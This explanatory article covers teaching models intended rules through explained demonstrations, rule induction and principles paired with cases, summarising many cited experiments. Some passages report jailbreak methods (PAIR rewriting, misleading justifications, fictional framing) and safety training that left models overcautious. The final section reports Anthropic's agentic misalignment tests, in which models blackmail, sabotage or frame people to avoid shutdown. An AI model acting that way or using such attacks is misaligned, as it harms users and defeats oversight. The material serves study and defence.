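A full test would keep a set of ambiguous demonstrations fixed and change only the explanations. For the restaurant example, the demonstrations could be three short, incomplete bookings, each answered with a question. The first version of the prompt would explain that a needed fact is missing, and the second that the request is short. The third would add text of similar length that gives no reason, and the fourth would add nothing. The researcher would then try all four on "How many days are there in June?" and on a long request for a party invitation with no date. A model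 that follows the explanations should ask a question only about the invitation with the first version and only about June with the second. If it responds to each request the same way with both versions, the explanations have not changed its rule. Running the test with the explanations before and after the answers would show whether placement matters.

The test should also cover several principles and models. *Can In-context Learners Learn a Reasoning Concept from Demonstrations?* (Štefánik and Kadlčík, 2023) kept the test questions fixed and compared random demonstrations with ones that required the same reasoning as the question, such as handling a double negation. Each of the four kinds of shared reasoning helped at least one model, but no model benefited from all four.

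### Writing the explanations

A one-sentence explanation is usually enough. Dhaini and colleagues found no clear relationship between an explanation's length and its benefit. The human explanations for sentence pairs averaged 11 words and did slightly better than those by GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 23. The explanations that models wrote for themselves were often the longest. The sentence should mention the specific fact that decides the case, such as the party size, since a general remark about being helpful would fit any response. Explanations should also vary in wording and cover the cases where the model should not ask a question, so that no phrase becomes a signal to ask one.

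The best place for an explanation depends on the model and on where its replies go. Worked reasoning before the answer is better for a weaker model that would otherwise answer immediately, although it made some older models worse. The model will then write reasoning before its own replies, and a program may have to remove it before the user sees them. For a model that already reasons before replying, a short explanation after each answer seems better, since it gives the author's reason without prescribing how to think. The model may imitate this format too, but the program can cut off the output when the reply ends.

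A language model can write most of the explanations if the author writes a few for it to imitate. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy on seven adversarial sets of sentence pairs rose from 61.4% to 69.8% with explanations that ChatGPT had written after seeing a few human ones. When ChatGPT wrote explanations without seeing human ones, four of the five tested models did worse than with no explanations. Honda and Oka needed only one human-written explanation per label. An expensive model may not be necessary for writing explanations, since GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini each gave the better result on three of the six datasets of Dhaini and colleagues. The author should still check that each explanation fits its own example, because mismatched explanations gave worse results than none.

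Tuning produced the larger gains in 2022, so the author should also try several wordings of the explanation on a small validation set. That set has to include requests for which the rival readings call for different responses. Otherwise, the author may choose the wording that best teaches the model to ask about bookings.

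## Asking the model to state the rule before applying it

Even when an author explains each demonstration, the model must still work out what the explanations have in common. The author can ask it to write one general rule that accounts for all the demonstrations, then apply that rule to the new request. Researchers call this rule induction. Unlike stating a principle beside each case, this method has the model write the rule. Its main attraction is that the author can read the rule, whereas an ordinary reply gives little sign of how the model interpreted the examples.

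### Four steps, and a wrong rule that passes

A single line in the prompt can ask for a rule, but a more careful procedure has four steps:

1. The model proposes several different rules that could explain the demonstrations.
2. The model applies each rule to every demonstration with the response hidden, and a program or another model compares the result with the hidden response.
3. The model repairs or drops each rule that gave a wrong response.
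4. The model applies the best remaining rule to the new request.

Suppose the prompt has five demonstrations. The model asks a question about the table for Friday, the flowers with no address, and the script with no location for the customer list. It answers "What is 1+1?" and carries out the complete order for a train ticket. It might then propose these rules:

| Proposed rule | Demonstrations that contradict it | Result |
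|---|---|---|
| Ask if a needed fact is missing | none | keep |
| Ask if the request is short | the sum, the script | repair or drop |
| Ask if it concerns a booking | the train ticket, the flowers, the script | repair or drop |
| Ask if the task involves people other than the user | none | keep |

The rule about other people is wrong, but none of the examples contradicts it. A restaurant table usually involves guests, the script emails customers, and the flowers go to the user's mother, while the sum and the train ticket concern only the user. A model that applied this rule would ask a needless question about "Text Ana that I'm running ten minutes late". It would also go ahead with "Translate this paragraph into French" when the user had forgotten to paste the paragraph.

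Adding either request to the demonstrations, with the right response, would eliminate the rule. The model's proposals therefore also help an author list rival readings.

Repaired rules also need checking. A model could turn "ask if the request is short" into "ask if the request is short, unless it is a sum, and also ask about scripts", which fits all five demonstrations only by listing the exceptions. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026) describes the same failure in programs, where a model adds separate branches for particular examples and the program then fails on new ones.

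### From instruction induction to hypothesis search

Researchers had developed the main parts of this procedure by 2023. Honovich and colleagues had a model turn a few examples into a written description of the task, which they called "instruction induction." The Hypotheses-to-Theories method added a filter, in which the model proposes rules while solving training problems and keeps a library of those that often lead to right answers. Hypothesis search, by Ruocheng Wang and colleagues, turns each written rule into a program and runs it on every example, so the check no longer depends on a model's judgment.

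Programs are exact, but many rules are hard to write as programs. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "Sam is a dragon". An English reader may conclude that Sam is dangerous, and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune, while a program can use only the facts about dragons that someone has put into it. No short program can decide whether a request lacks "a needed fact", so a model has to check the restaurant rules in ordinary language, and the model can make mistakes.

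*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested hypothesis search on 100 puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote 64 rules, condensed them into eight, and wrote eight programs for each. When a program failed on an example, GPT-4o received the error and had up to three chances to fix the program. The program that fit the most examples was then tested on one new list.

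Hypothesis search got 48.7% of the new lists right, compared with 52.1% for people. When GPT-4o wrote a program directly from the examples, it got 35.9%. Some of hypothesis search's gain over the direct method may come from extra attempts, since it could call the model up to 257 times per puzzle, while the direct method wrote a single program.

In the error analysis, at least one of the 64 rules was right in 46.4% of trials, but condensing them to eight removed every right rule in about a quarter of those trials. When a right rule survived, the resulting program handled the new list 95.9% of the time. Repairs mostly fixed programming errors. When the rule itself was wrong, they produced a program that fit every example only 4.3% of the time. It therefore makes sense to put more effort into proposing varied rules than into repairing bad ones, and to avoid merging rules that only look alike.

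Of the programs that transformed the new list correctly, 45.4% did not implement the true rule, according to a language model's comparison of the two. One new case is therefore weak evidence for a rule, so an author should test the rules that pass it on several requests for which they give different outputs.

### When stating the rule lowers accuracy

Zhu tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver must translate another. The models either answered directly or wrote a rule in words, which they could revise up to five times after seeing their errors on the given sentences. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved on the first attempt.

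| Model | No stated rule | Rule revised in a single context | Rule passed between separate stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6 | 32.6 | 63.1 |

Stating and revising a rule in a single context cut both models' scores by about half. Zhu suggests that putting a rule into words loses small details the model could otherwise take from the examples, and that each revision can lose more. Zhu also suggests that the rule, the errors and the earlier attempts compete for the model's attention when they share a context. The experiment did not test these causes separately. Its scoring was also stricter for stated rules than for direct answers, because an answer based on a stated rule counted only if the model had first used the rule to translate two pairs of hidden example sentences correctly.

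The last column shows Zhu's method, hourglass reasoning, which divides the work among separate calls to the model. One call describes the structure of the examples, another derives the rule, a third works out how to apply it, and a fourth revises it. Each call receives the original examples and the current description or rule, but not the reasoning that produced that description or rule. With five attempts per puzzle, Gemini solved 79.9% of the puzzles with this method and 68.1% by answering directly. GPT-5.5 still did slightly better without a rule, at 67.4% against 63.1%.

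The separation also mattered on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles where the solver infers how one colored grid turns into another. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% with ordinary revision of a program and 60.6% with the hourglass method, but 41.5% when it had to write the same kind of rule without separate calls. Without separate calls, Gemini's score fell further, from 54.4% with ordinary revision to 31.6%. An author who wants the model to state a rule should therefore ask for it in one conversation and have the model apply it in another. The hourglass method used two to three times as much text as ordinary revision, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

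Smaller models may need training before stating a rule helps them. In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images, tasks that make no sense without examples. In one, the model has to infer which arithmetic operation a question mark between two numbers represents. The table shows average percent accuracy on tasks from two benchmarks.

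| Method | VL-ICL | TrueMICL |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 59.9 | 32.8 |
| Think before answering | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| State the rule, then apply it | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| State the rule after training to do so | 78.5 | 61.9 |

Asking the model for a rule raised scores 14 to 20 points above those from a general instruction to think. But on VL-ICL, the model did much better when it answered directly. Giving it worked examples of rule induction helped even less than asking for a rule, with scores of 31.7% and 30.9%.

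The researchers had a larger reasoning model solve similar tasks from written descriptions of the images. They kept only solutions with both the right answer and the right rule, trained the small model on them, and then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers in the required format. But reinforcement learning without those solutions was enough for most of the improvement. Across all eight tasks, accuracy was 49.7% before training, 68.2% after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.3% after the full procedure.

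### When one example is wrong

A strict check drops any rule that fails on a single demonstration. If one demonstration contains a mistake, the check drops the right rule and may keep a contrived one that fits the mistake. Ranking rules by how many demonstrations they fit is safer. Parab and colleagues did this whenever no program fit every example.

A single mistake should make little difference to a careful learner. Suppose that seven of eight demonstrations fit addition and one fits multiplication. With the likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05 from the earlier calculation, the eight together multiply the odds for addition over multiplication by

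(0.95 ÷ 0.05)^(7−1) = 19⁶ ≈ 47 million.

Language models are much easier to mislead. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", then asked for "6 ? 3". In some prompts, one example used a different operation, such as "7 ? 2 = 5". In another task, the models had to learn invented words, and one example gave a wrong meaning. Across both tasks, one wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy fell even when the prompt also had seven correct examples, and the size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position.

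The models often followed the wrong example rather than making random errors. When the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer matched the example's operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operations would have matched it about half the time.

The models' internal activity showed signs of both operations in the early and middle layers, and a clear preference for an answer formed only in the late layers. Switching off a few of the attention heads that responded most to the wrong example improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms. The prompts already told the models to think step by step, so reasoning before the answer did not prevent the problem, at least in models this small.

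Stating the rule can help an author find mistakes in the demonstrations. Suppose one demonstration mistakenly shows the model asking "For how many people?" after the request "Book a table for four at 7 on Friday". The rule "Ask if a needed fact is missing" would fit every demonstration except that one. If the procedure lists the demonstrations that the best rule doesn't fit, the author can see that this one needs correcting. If the model is instead told to revise the rule to fit every demonstration, it might add an exception for tables of four.

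### Guidelines drawn from contrasting cases

The same approach can produce a longer written policy. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3 models write guidelines for telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, such as two requests for fiction of which only one asks for something dangerous. The procedure starts from a small set of labeled cases of both kinds:

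1. The model generates more cases like these and keeps the ones it labels consistently.
2. It drafts a guideline based on what a request would accomplish instead of how the user phrased it.
3. It applies the guideline to 200 cases, and then rewrites it after seeing up to eight harmful requests it failed to refuse and up to eight harmless ones it refused.
4. After four rewrites, it selects the version that does best on another 200 cases.

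Showing the model both kinds of error matters because a guideline rewritten only to catch harmful requests could make a model refuse nearly everything. The table shows the average of two percentages on WildJailbreak, a set of requests designed to get around safeguards: how often the model avoided unsafe responses to harmful requests, and how often it answered harmless ones.

| Guidance in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
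|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Selected demonstrations | 77.1 | 84.8 | 84.5 |
| Policy based on OpenAI's usage rules | 86.0 | 89.6 | 92.8 |
| The model's own guideline | 77.6 | 96.0 | 94.3 |

For the two larger models, a guideline derived from cases worked better than demonstrations in the prompt. It also worked better than the general policy, perhaps because the model had written it for this kind of request. The smallest model wrote a poor guideline. When it used the 8-billion-parameter model's guideline instead, its score rose from 77.6% to 92.8%, so its main difficulty was writing the rule rather than applying it. Rewriting did not always improve a guideline, but in five of six settings the version the model selected was also the best on new requests.

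The researchers then trained the models on responses written with the guideline, but left the guideline out of the training prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.7% without the guideline in its prompt, so it kept more than half of the gain. But it also became overcautious, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 96.7% to 83.3%. Attacks tailored to the trained models still succeeded on 28% to 65% of the harmful behaviors they targeted.

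### Reading the rule, and checking that the model follows it

People can catch mistakes in a written rule by reading it. The smallest model's guideline was to respond as usual if a request was clearly fictional, which lets a user obtain harmful material by asking for a story. The better guideline was to refuse harmful requests even in a fictional context. A person could correct the faulty exception in a minute, without running a test. In the restaurant example, an author who reads "ask if the task involves people other than the user" can correct the rule or add a demonstration that contradicts it.

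But a stated rule may not describe what the model does. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters on artificial concepts. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a few of the attributes determined whether the item belonged to the concept. The models saw 100 or 200 labeled items, enough to rule out every other concept of the same form. They then classified new items directly and, separately, stated the rule.

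The models classified 67% to 83% of the new items correctly when they answered directly. When the researchers applied each model's stated rule to the same items, only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, and guessing would give 50%. The stated rules contradicted about a third of the correct direct answers. No model named exactly the attributes that mattered, and most of the rules listed nearly all of them. The models were much more accurate when the researchers gave them the true rule, so applying a rule was not the main problem. An author reading one of these rules would have learned little about how the model classified items.

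One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that a direct answer can draw on several rules at once. If *h* is a rule, *D* the demonstrations, *x* a new request and *y* the response, an ideal learner would answer with probability

*P*(*y* | *D*, *x*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *D*) · *P*(*y* | *h*, *x*),

where the sum runs over all the rules. Suppose one rule has a probability of 0.4 and calls for proceeding, while two others have 0.3 each and call for a question. Weighing all three favors asking, at 0.6. A model that first commits to the most probable rule would proceed. Stating one rule discards whatever the others contributed.

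Training can bring a model's stated rules and its classifications closer together. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to classify items and to state the rule. It then classified 98% of new items correctly and stated the right rule for 97% of the concepts. A copy trained only to state rules got 96% of them right, but its direct classification fell to chance. So a model that can state a rule won't necessarily act on it. One of the models trained on safety guidelines reasoned that a harmless request for a story was fine to answer, and then refused it.

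An author can check for this mismatch in the restaurant example without training the model. The author asks for the rule in one conversation, then sends 20 new requests, some complete and some not, in separate conversations that contain only the demonstrations. For each request, the author works out by hand whether the stated rule calls for a question and checks whether the model asked one. If the rule and the replies disagree on many requests, correcting the wording of the rule will not by itself correct the model. The author has to give the model the corrected rule and run the same requests again.

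## Writing the principle beside each case

A model that writes its own rule may get the rule wrong or give replies that don't match it. The author usually knows the principle already and can write it beside the case it explains. The principle then identifies which features of the case matter, and the case makes the principle's wording concrete. For example, the principle "Ask when a needed fact is missing" leaves unclear whether a booking "needs" the user's preference for a window seat. No definition of "needed" will cover every such detail, but a single case can show whether to ask about the seat.

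### The parts of an entry

An entry of this kind has four parts. Suppose the restaurant has one sitting a night, so a booking requires only a day and a party size.

| Part | Restaurant example |
|---|---|
| Principle | Ask a question when the task depends on a fact that the user left out and that the model can't look up or safely assume. |
| Case | "Book me a table for Friday." The model asks for how many people. |
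| Reason | The restaurant can't hold a table without knowing the size of the party, and nothing in the request suggests a number. |
| Nearby case with the opposite answer | "Book me a table for two on Friday." The model books the table. |

The two cases together exclude the rules "ask if the request is short", "ask if it concerns a booking" and "always ask", because the second request is a short booking and gets no question. But they also fit the rule "ask if the request contains no number", which the principle excludes. A model that followed that rule would ask a needless question when a user asked for the capital of France.

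The cases also clarify the principle. Neither request mentions a window seat, but the model still books the second table, which shows that a seating preference isn't a fact the task depends on.

The invented numbers from the earlier calculation give a sense of how much each part contributes. The intended principle began with a probability of 20%, and one incomplete booking left it there. Suppose that the written principle, like a demonstration, has a likelihood of 0.95 under the reading it fits and 0.05 under the other three. Adding it to the booking gives

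(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

The nearby case alone would have the same effect as the principle, since it also contradicts all three rival readings. Together, the principle and the nearby case raise the probability of the intended reading to about 99%. The calculation overstates the principle's effect because it assumes that the model understands the words as the author does.

### How published specifications pair them

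Developers have no standard format to copy, and Kembery and colleagues observe that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs. OpenAI's October 2025 model spec comes close to the four-part entry. Each section states a principle and the level of authority needed to override it, then gives examples of good and bad replies. Many replies have a short caption explaining why they are good or bad. Separate commentary gives OpenAI's reasons without instructing the model.

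The captions can give a reason that nobody could infer from the reply. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI wants an answer that keeps the magic alive and counts a flat "no" as a violation. A model that saw only this example might learn to be vague about all mythical creatures. The caption explains that the user could be a parent listening with a child.

A bad reply to the same request rules out one response, but it doesn't show when that response would have been right. A nearby case can show this, and OpenAI sometimes provides one too. In the section on how much a model may do without approval, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the model to go ahead and book everything. In the good reply, the model first lists its assumptions, including nonstop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks the user to confirm them. In the other example, a user whose coding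 app is set to apply changes automatically asks for a fix to a memory leak, and the model changes the code without asking first.

These two examples differ in subject, cost and setting, so alone they would fit the rule "confirm travel plans but not code changes". The principle identifies the difference that matters, which is whether the user and the model already share an understanding of what the model may do. In the coding example, the design of the app had established that understanding. A closer comparison for the travel example would be the same trip to London with the budget and flights already agreed.

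OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and removed much of the detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to infer what a user wants. This context can supply a fact missing from a short request.

One new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, states the principle and the case together. The model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, since someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model may help the user reflect, but it must not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. The passage doesn't include an example of an angry email that the model should send without comment.

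Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on reasons, mostly explaining why Claude should act in certain ways while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes matters. Askell and colleagues' warning about always recommending professional help is one such explanation. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference.

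### What a clear instruction adds to ambiguous examples

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, used a benchmark called AmbiBench to test the effect of stating the principle. In its six tasks, a person or model labels sentences X or Y, and each sentence has two features that could determine the label. If "The hawk is in the canyon" is X and "The director is in the museum" is Y, X could stand for an animal or for an outdoor location. "The hiker is in the meadow" separates the two rules, because the hiker is human but the meadow is outdoors. Other sentences pair a religious leader with the gender of a pronoun, or a proper noun with a negation.

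In the first experiment, the prompt had two ambiguous examples and one sentence that distinguished between the possible rules. One version of the instruction named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise", and the other left it out. Each model answered 720 prompts per version, and 84 people answered one prompt each.

When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The exception was negation, which people chose as the relevant feature every time. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and two instruction-trained versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. All the other models did poorly, including the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and several smaller instruction-trained models.

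Neither size nor instruction training alone was therefore enough for a model to benefit from a written principle. Si and colleagues later found the same difference between text-davinci-002 and the original GPT-3 in their steering experiments. Current models easily follow one-line instructions, so the weaker models' failures are little evidence about how current models behave.

The second experiment withheld the feature throughout and showed up to 20 labeled sentences, one after another. The two features varied independently. The first sentence leaves one possible rule for each feature, and every later sentence has an even chance of separating them. After *n* sentences, the probability that the rule is still undetermined is

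(1/2)^(*n*−1),

or one in 16 after five sentences. An ideal learner would therefore rarely need more than a handful. The 96 people in this experiment did worse than that, and about as well as a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. The best model, text-davinci-002, clearly outperformed them but also fell well short of the ideal. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling this superhuman, since the participants may have become tired or distracted. Still, people who are nearly perfect when someone tells them the rule can struggle to infer it from examples.

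The researchers also fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. The model had apparently learned from the ambiguous prompts to use later examples to settle what earlier ones left open, which practice with the format alone did not teach it.

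Models could label examples well without being able to name the rule. After 20 examples, the two best models sometimes identified the withheld category, especially when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled with other categories.

A more practical test used commands for creating cloud storage. In both examples, the user had a Japanese name and the storage was in Japan, so it was unclear whether the region should depend on the name. An author might not notice this ambiguity in a long command. For users with other names, text-davinci-002 chose Japan only some of the time, and it chose another region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a Greek name, for instance, made it nearly perfect on other Greek names. The researchers did not try a written principle here, but "Use the Japanese region for every user" would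 cover all names.

AmbiBench is simpler than most real tasks. Only two rules compete, and the instruction names the right one in words that need little interpretation. People rarely disagree about whether a meadow is outdoors, but they may well disagree about whether a fact is "needed". The clear instruction also never came with more than two examples, and those were ambiguous. The experiment therefore shows how much it helps to add a principle to cases, but it doesn't measure the benefit of adding cases when the principle is already stated.

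### Long rules against a short principle with cases

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, come closer to that second question. They adapted OpenAI's deliberative alignment for smaller open models. This method trains a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. They compare detailed rules to statutes and cases to precedents. A rule against generating any cyberattack, for example, would make a model refuse to help a teacher with a harmless exercise in which students attack a simple website set up for the class.

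The long version of their guidance describes 12 categories of hazard and adds objectives, defaults and style guidelines. The short version has a minimal principle, such as reflecting on social norms and the law, and a few illustrative cases. The researchers put each version in the prompt and told the model to analyze the request before answering. They sent 313 harmful requests, both as written and in two disguised forms. In PAIR, another model rewrites the request repeatedly until it gets through, and in PAP, the request comes with a misleading justification. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more useful help.

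| Model | Form of request | No added guidance | Long rules | Short principle and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | As written | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 38.4 | 63.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAP | 16.5 | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | As written | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | PAIR | 31.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | PAP | 35.5 | 42.0 | 32.3 |
| Deepthought-8B | As written | 7.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
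| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 69.3 | 41.2 | 38.5 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 40.3 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The short set of cases did better than the long rules in all nine rows, though often by only a few points. Under PAIR, however, both versions made both Llama models more harmful than they were with no guidance. The smaller model's score rose from 38 to 64 with the long rules and to 58 with the cases. An author who compared only the two prompts would choose the cases and end up with a model less safe than it was without either prompt.

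Deepthought-8B, the only one of the three built to reason before answering, improved with either version. The Llama models normally refuse at once, and the instruction to analyze the request may have led them to reason their way out of refusing. One of the paper's sample replies fits this explanation. Given the long rules and a question about assassination techniques, Llama-3-8B concluded that the request broke none of them and began to answer. With the short version it correctly refused, even though it had just reasoned that the user might have an educational purpose and that it would therefore give an informative reply.

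The long rules also made all three models less helpful on 250 safe requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules draw attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs, and away from hazards the list doesn't name.

The experiment can't show that the cases caused the improvement, because the short prompt differed from the long one in at least three ways. It had fewer rules, added cases, and different closing instructions. The long prompt told the model to cite the relevant policies and decide according to them, while the short one told it to consider social norms and the law and decide according to the safety of the request. To separate these effects, a researcher would need four prompts with the same closing instructions: long rules with and without cases, and a short principle with and without cases.

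The researchers next fine-tuned two of the models on responses to 500 harmful requests. The models had written one set of responses when given the long rules (here in a version for the relevant hazard) and another when given the short principle and cases. A third set repeated a fixed refusal. The training prompts left out the guidance. The table gives the same measure of harm for disguised requests.

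| Responses used in training | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 16.5 | 69.3 | 40.3 |
| Fixed refusal | 32.0 | 8.0 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning from long rules | 33.9 | 13.6 | 67.5 | 28.9 |
| Reasoning from a short principle and cases | 27.5 | 10.6 | 66.0 | 24.6 |

After training, the short version no longer increased harm, and it again did better than the long rules throughout. It did so even though GPT-4o had filtered the rule-based responses for quality, while the case-based ones still included refusals without reasoning and some responses that complied with harmful requests. Training on fixed refusals gave the lowest scores in three of the four columns, but the models also refused many safe requests, as one would expect when every demonstration has the same response. Training on the case-based reasoning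 caused fewer of these refusals, and the share of safe requests that Llama-3-8B answered fell from 88.0% to 85.2%.

Case-augmented deliberative alignment, the paper's final method, replaces these fixed responses with reinforcement learning. The model reads a harmful request with the short principle and cases, and its reply earns a reward of

- −1 if it complies,
- 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning,
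- 1 if it refuses with reasoning.

A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. For Llama-3-8B, the success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 44.4% to 20.4%, compared with 30.5% after fine-tuning on the case-based responses. The model answered 89.1% of safe requests. The reward checks only that some reasoning is present, because the researchers found the reasoning generally sound when the refusal was right. They did not run the same reinforcement learning with the long rules, so the gain over fine-tuning doesn't show whether cases are better than rules.

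### How specific to make the principle

A principle can be too broad to exclude anything. "Be helpful" fits asking for the party size, guessing it, and asking about the window seat. "Ask for the party size when a user books a restaurant table without giving it" is too narrow, because it only repeats the case and doesn't help when a user orders flowers without giving an address. The principle in the four-part entry falls between these two because it describes why the fact matters without listing facts.

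OpenAI's practical standard is that a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader would recognize as clearly inside or outside the rules. To test the restaurant principle this way, an author could give two colleagues ten new requests and have each decide separately when the model should ask. Requests on which they disagree show where the wording is vague. Another case will probably fix a disagreement about one borderline fact, such as the seating preference, but the principle itself needs rewriting if the disagreement recurs across unrelated requests.

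Specific rules are most useful where a model lacks information. A model has access to little beyond the current conversation, so it can't determine how the user will use the answer or what safeguards exist elsewhere. OpenAI argues that explicit guidance makes behavior more predictable in these situations, even if a capable model could eventually work out the right answer.

Other rules only compensate for a weak model, and an author can drop them when the model improves. OpenAI's spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this without the advice. In the restaurant example, a list of facts to ask about ("party size, date, delivery address") might help a small model. But if Jin and colleagues are right about how named categories affect attention, the list could also lead the model to ask only about those facts.

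### When the case and the principle disagree

Sooner or later, an author will write a case that seems right but breaks the principle. Suppose a user says, "Remind me tomorrow to call my mother," and the model sets a reminder for 9 a.m. and mentions the time. A reminder depends on a time, and the user didn't give one, so the principle seems to require the model to ask for one. But most users would rather get the reminder than be asked.

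The author has to decide whether the principle or the case is mistaken. In this example it is the principle, or at least its wording, because "safely assume" doesn't make clear that an assumption is safe if the user can easily see and change it. The author could add that to the principle and keep the reminder as a case. The author then needs to check the change against the older cases. The restaurant would probably let the user change the party size too, but perhaps not on a full Friday night, so it is still right to ask about the number of people.

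If the author can't find a reason for treating the reminder differently, the case is probably wrong. Adding "except for reminders" to the principle would make it consistent with the case, but it wouldn't help the model with calendar entries or alarms.

When a principle conflicts with the example below it, the model has to rely on their purpose. OpenAI's spec ranks instructions by authority, but that ranking doesn't resolve the conflict because the principle and the example belong to the same section. OpenAI tells the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and says in its account of the spec that the opening statement of goals should help when it is unclear how a rule applies.

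If a case contradicts its principle, an author who writes only a prompt can state which should prevail, for instance by saying that the cases illustrate the principle and don't limit it. Removing the contradiction is safer. Neither AmbiBench nor the safety experiments tested such a case, and in Jiao and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a single wrong example often changed a small model's answer.

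## Fine-tuning on responses that give their reasons

An author who fine-tunes a model can put the reason in each demonstrated response instead of in the prompt. For the request "Book me a table for Friday", the response might become "For how many people? The restaurant can't hold a table without a number." The user reads this reason as part of the reply, unlike the hidden reasoning that many models write beforehand.

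### An explanation that names one feature

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can determine which of several rival readings a model learns. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to move around a small grid and pick the odd one out of four objects. In training, the right object differed from the others in color, shape and texture all at once, so an agent could earn every reward by using any one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. The agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

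Some agents also had to predict short explanations during training, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Each group's explanations mentioned only one of the three features. The rewards were the same for every group.

| Feature | Chosen by agents without explanations | Chosen by agents whose explanations named it |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
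| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Agents trained without explanations favored color, the easiest feature to learn. Training with explanations shifted this preference, even to texture in most cases. The agents did not need explanations during the test, because the effect came from what they had learned. One part of the network predicted the explanation and another chose the action, both using the same internal memory. Predicting the word "striped" required that memory to represent texture, and the part that chose actions could then use that information.

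In related odd-one-out tasks, explanations drawn at random gave no benefit, so extra text to predict was not enough. Giving the agents the explanations as input did not help either, and it hurt performance when they also had to predict the explanations, presumably because they could copy the text.

These agents began with no knowledge of language and saw similar explanations many times, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about language models. The closest equivalent for a language model is training it to write the explanation along with the answer. *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as a way to make models rely less on misleading features.

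### Training on scenarios like the test

The largest published gains from this approach come from Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, which occurs when a model working as an agent protects itself or its goal by unethical means. The evaluation places the model in a fictional situation with a goal and some tools, such as email. It then presents a threat, such as a plan to shut the model down, and a way to remove that threat by doing something wrong. The misalignment rate is the share of trials in which the model takes the wrong action.

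This rate averaged 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 across Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios. The researchers first tried training the model on good conduct in scenarios much like these. Claude generated tens of thousands of such scenarios, and a language model kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%.

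The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt when generating the responses, and deleted those instructions before training. In the most successful version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and within the rules, and leave final decisions to people. The model discussed its values and obligations more often in these responses, whereas in the earlier ones it might simply pass over the temptation. Training on the new responses lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%.

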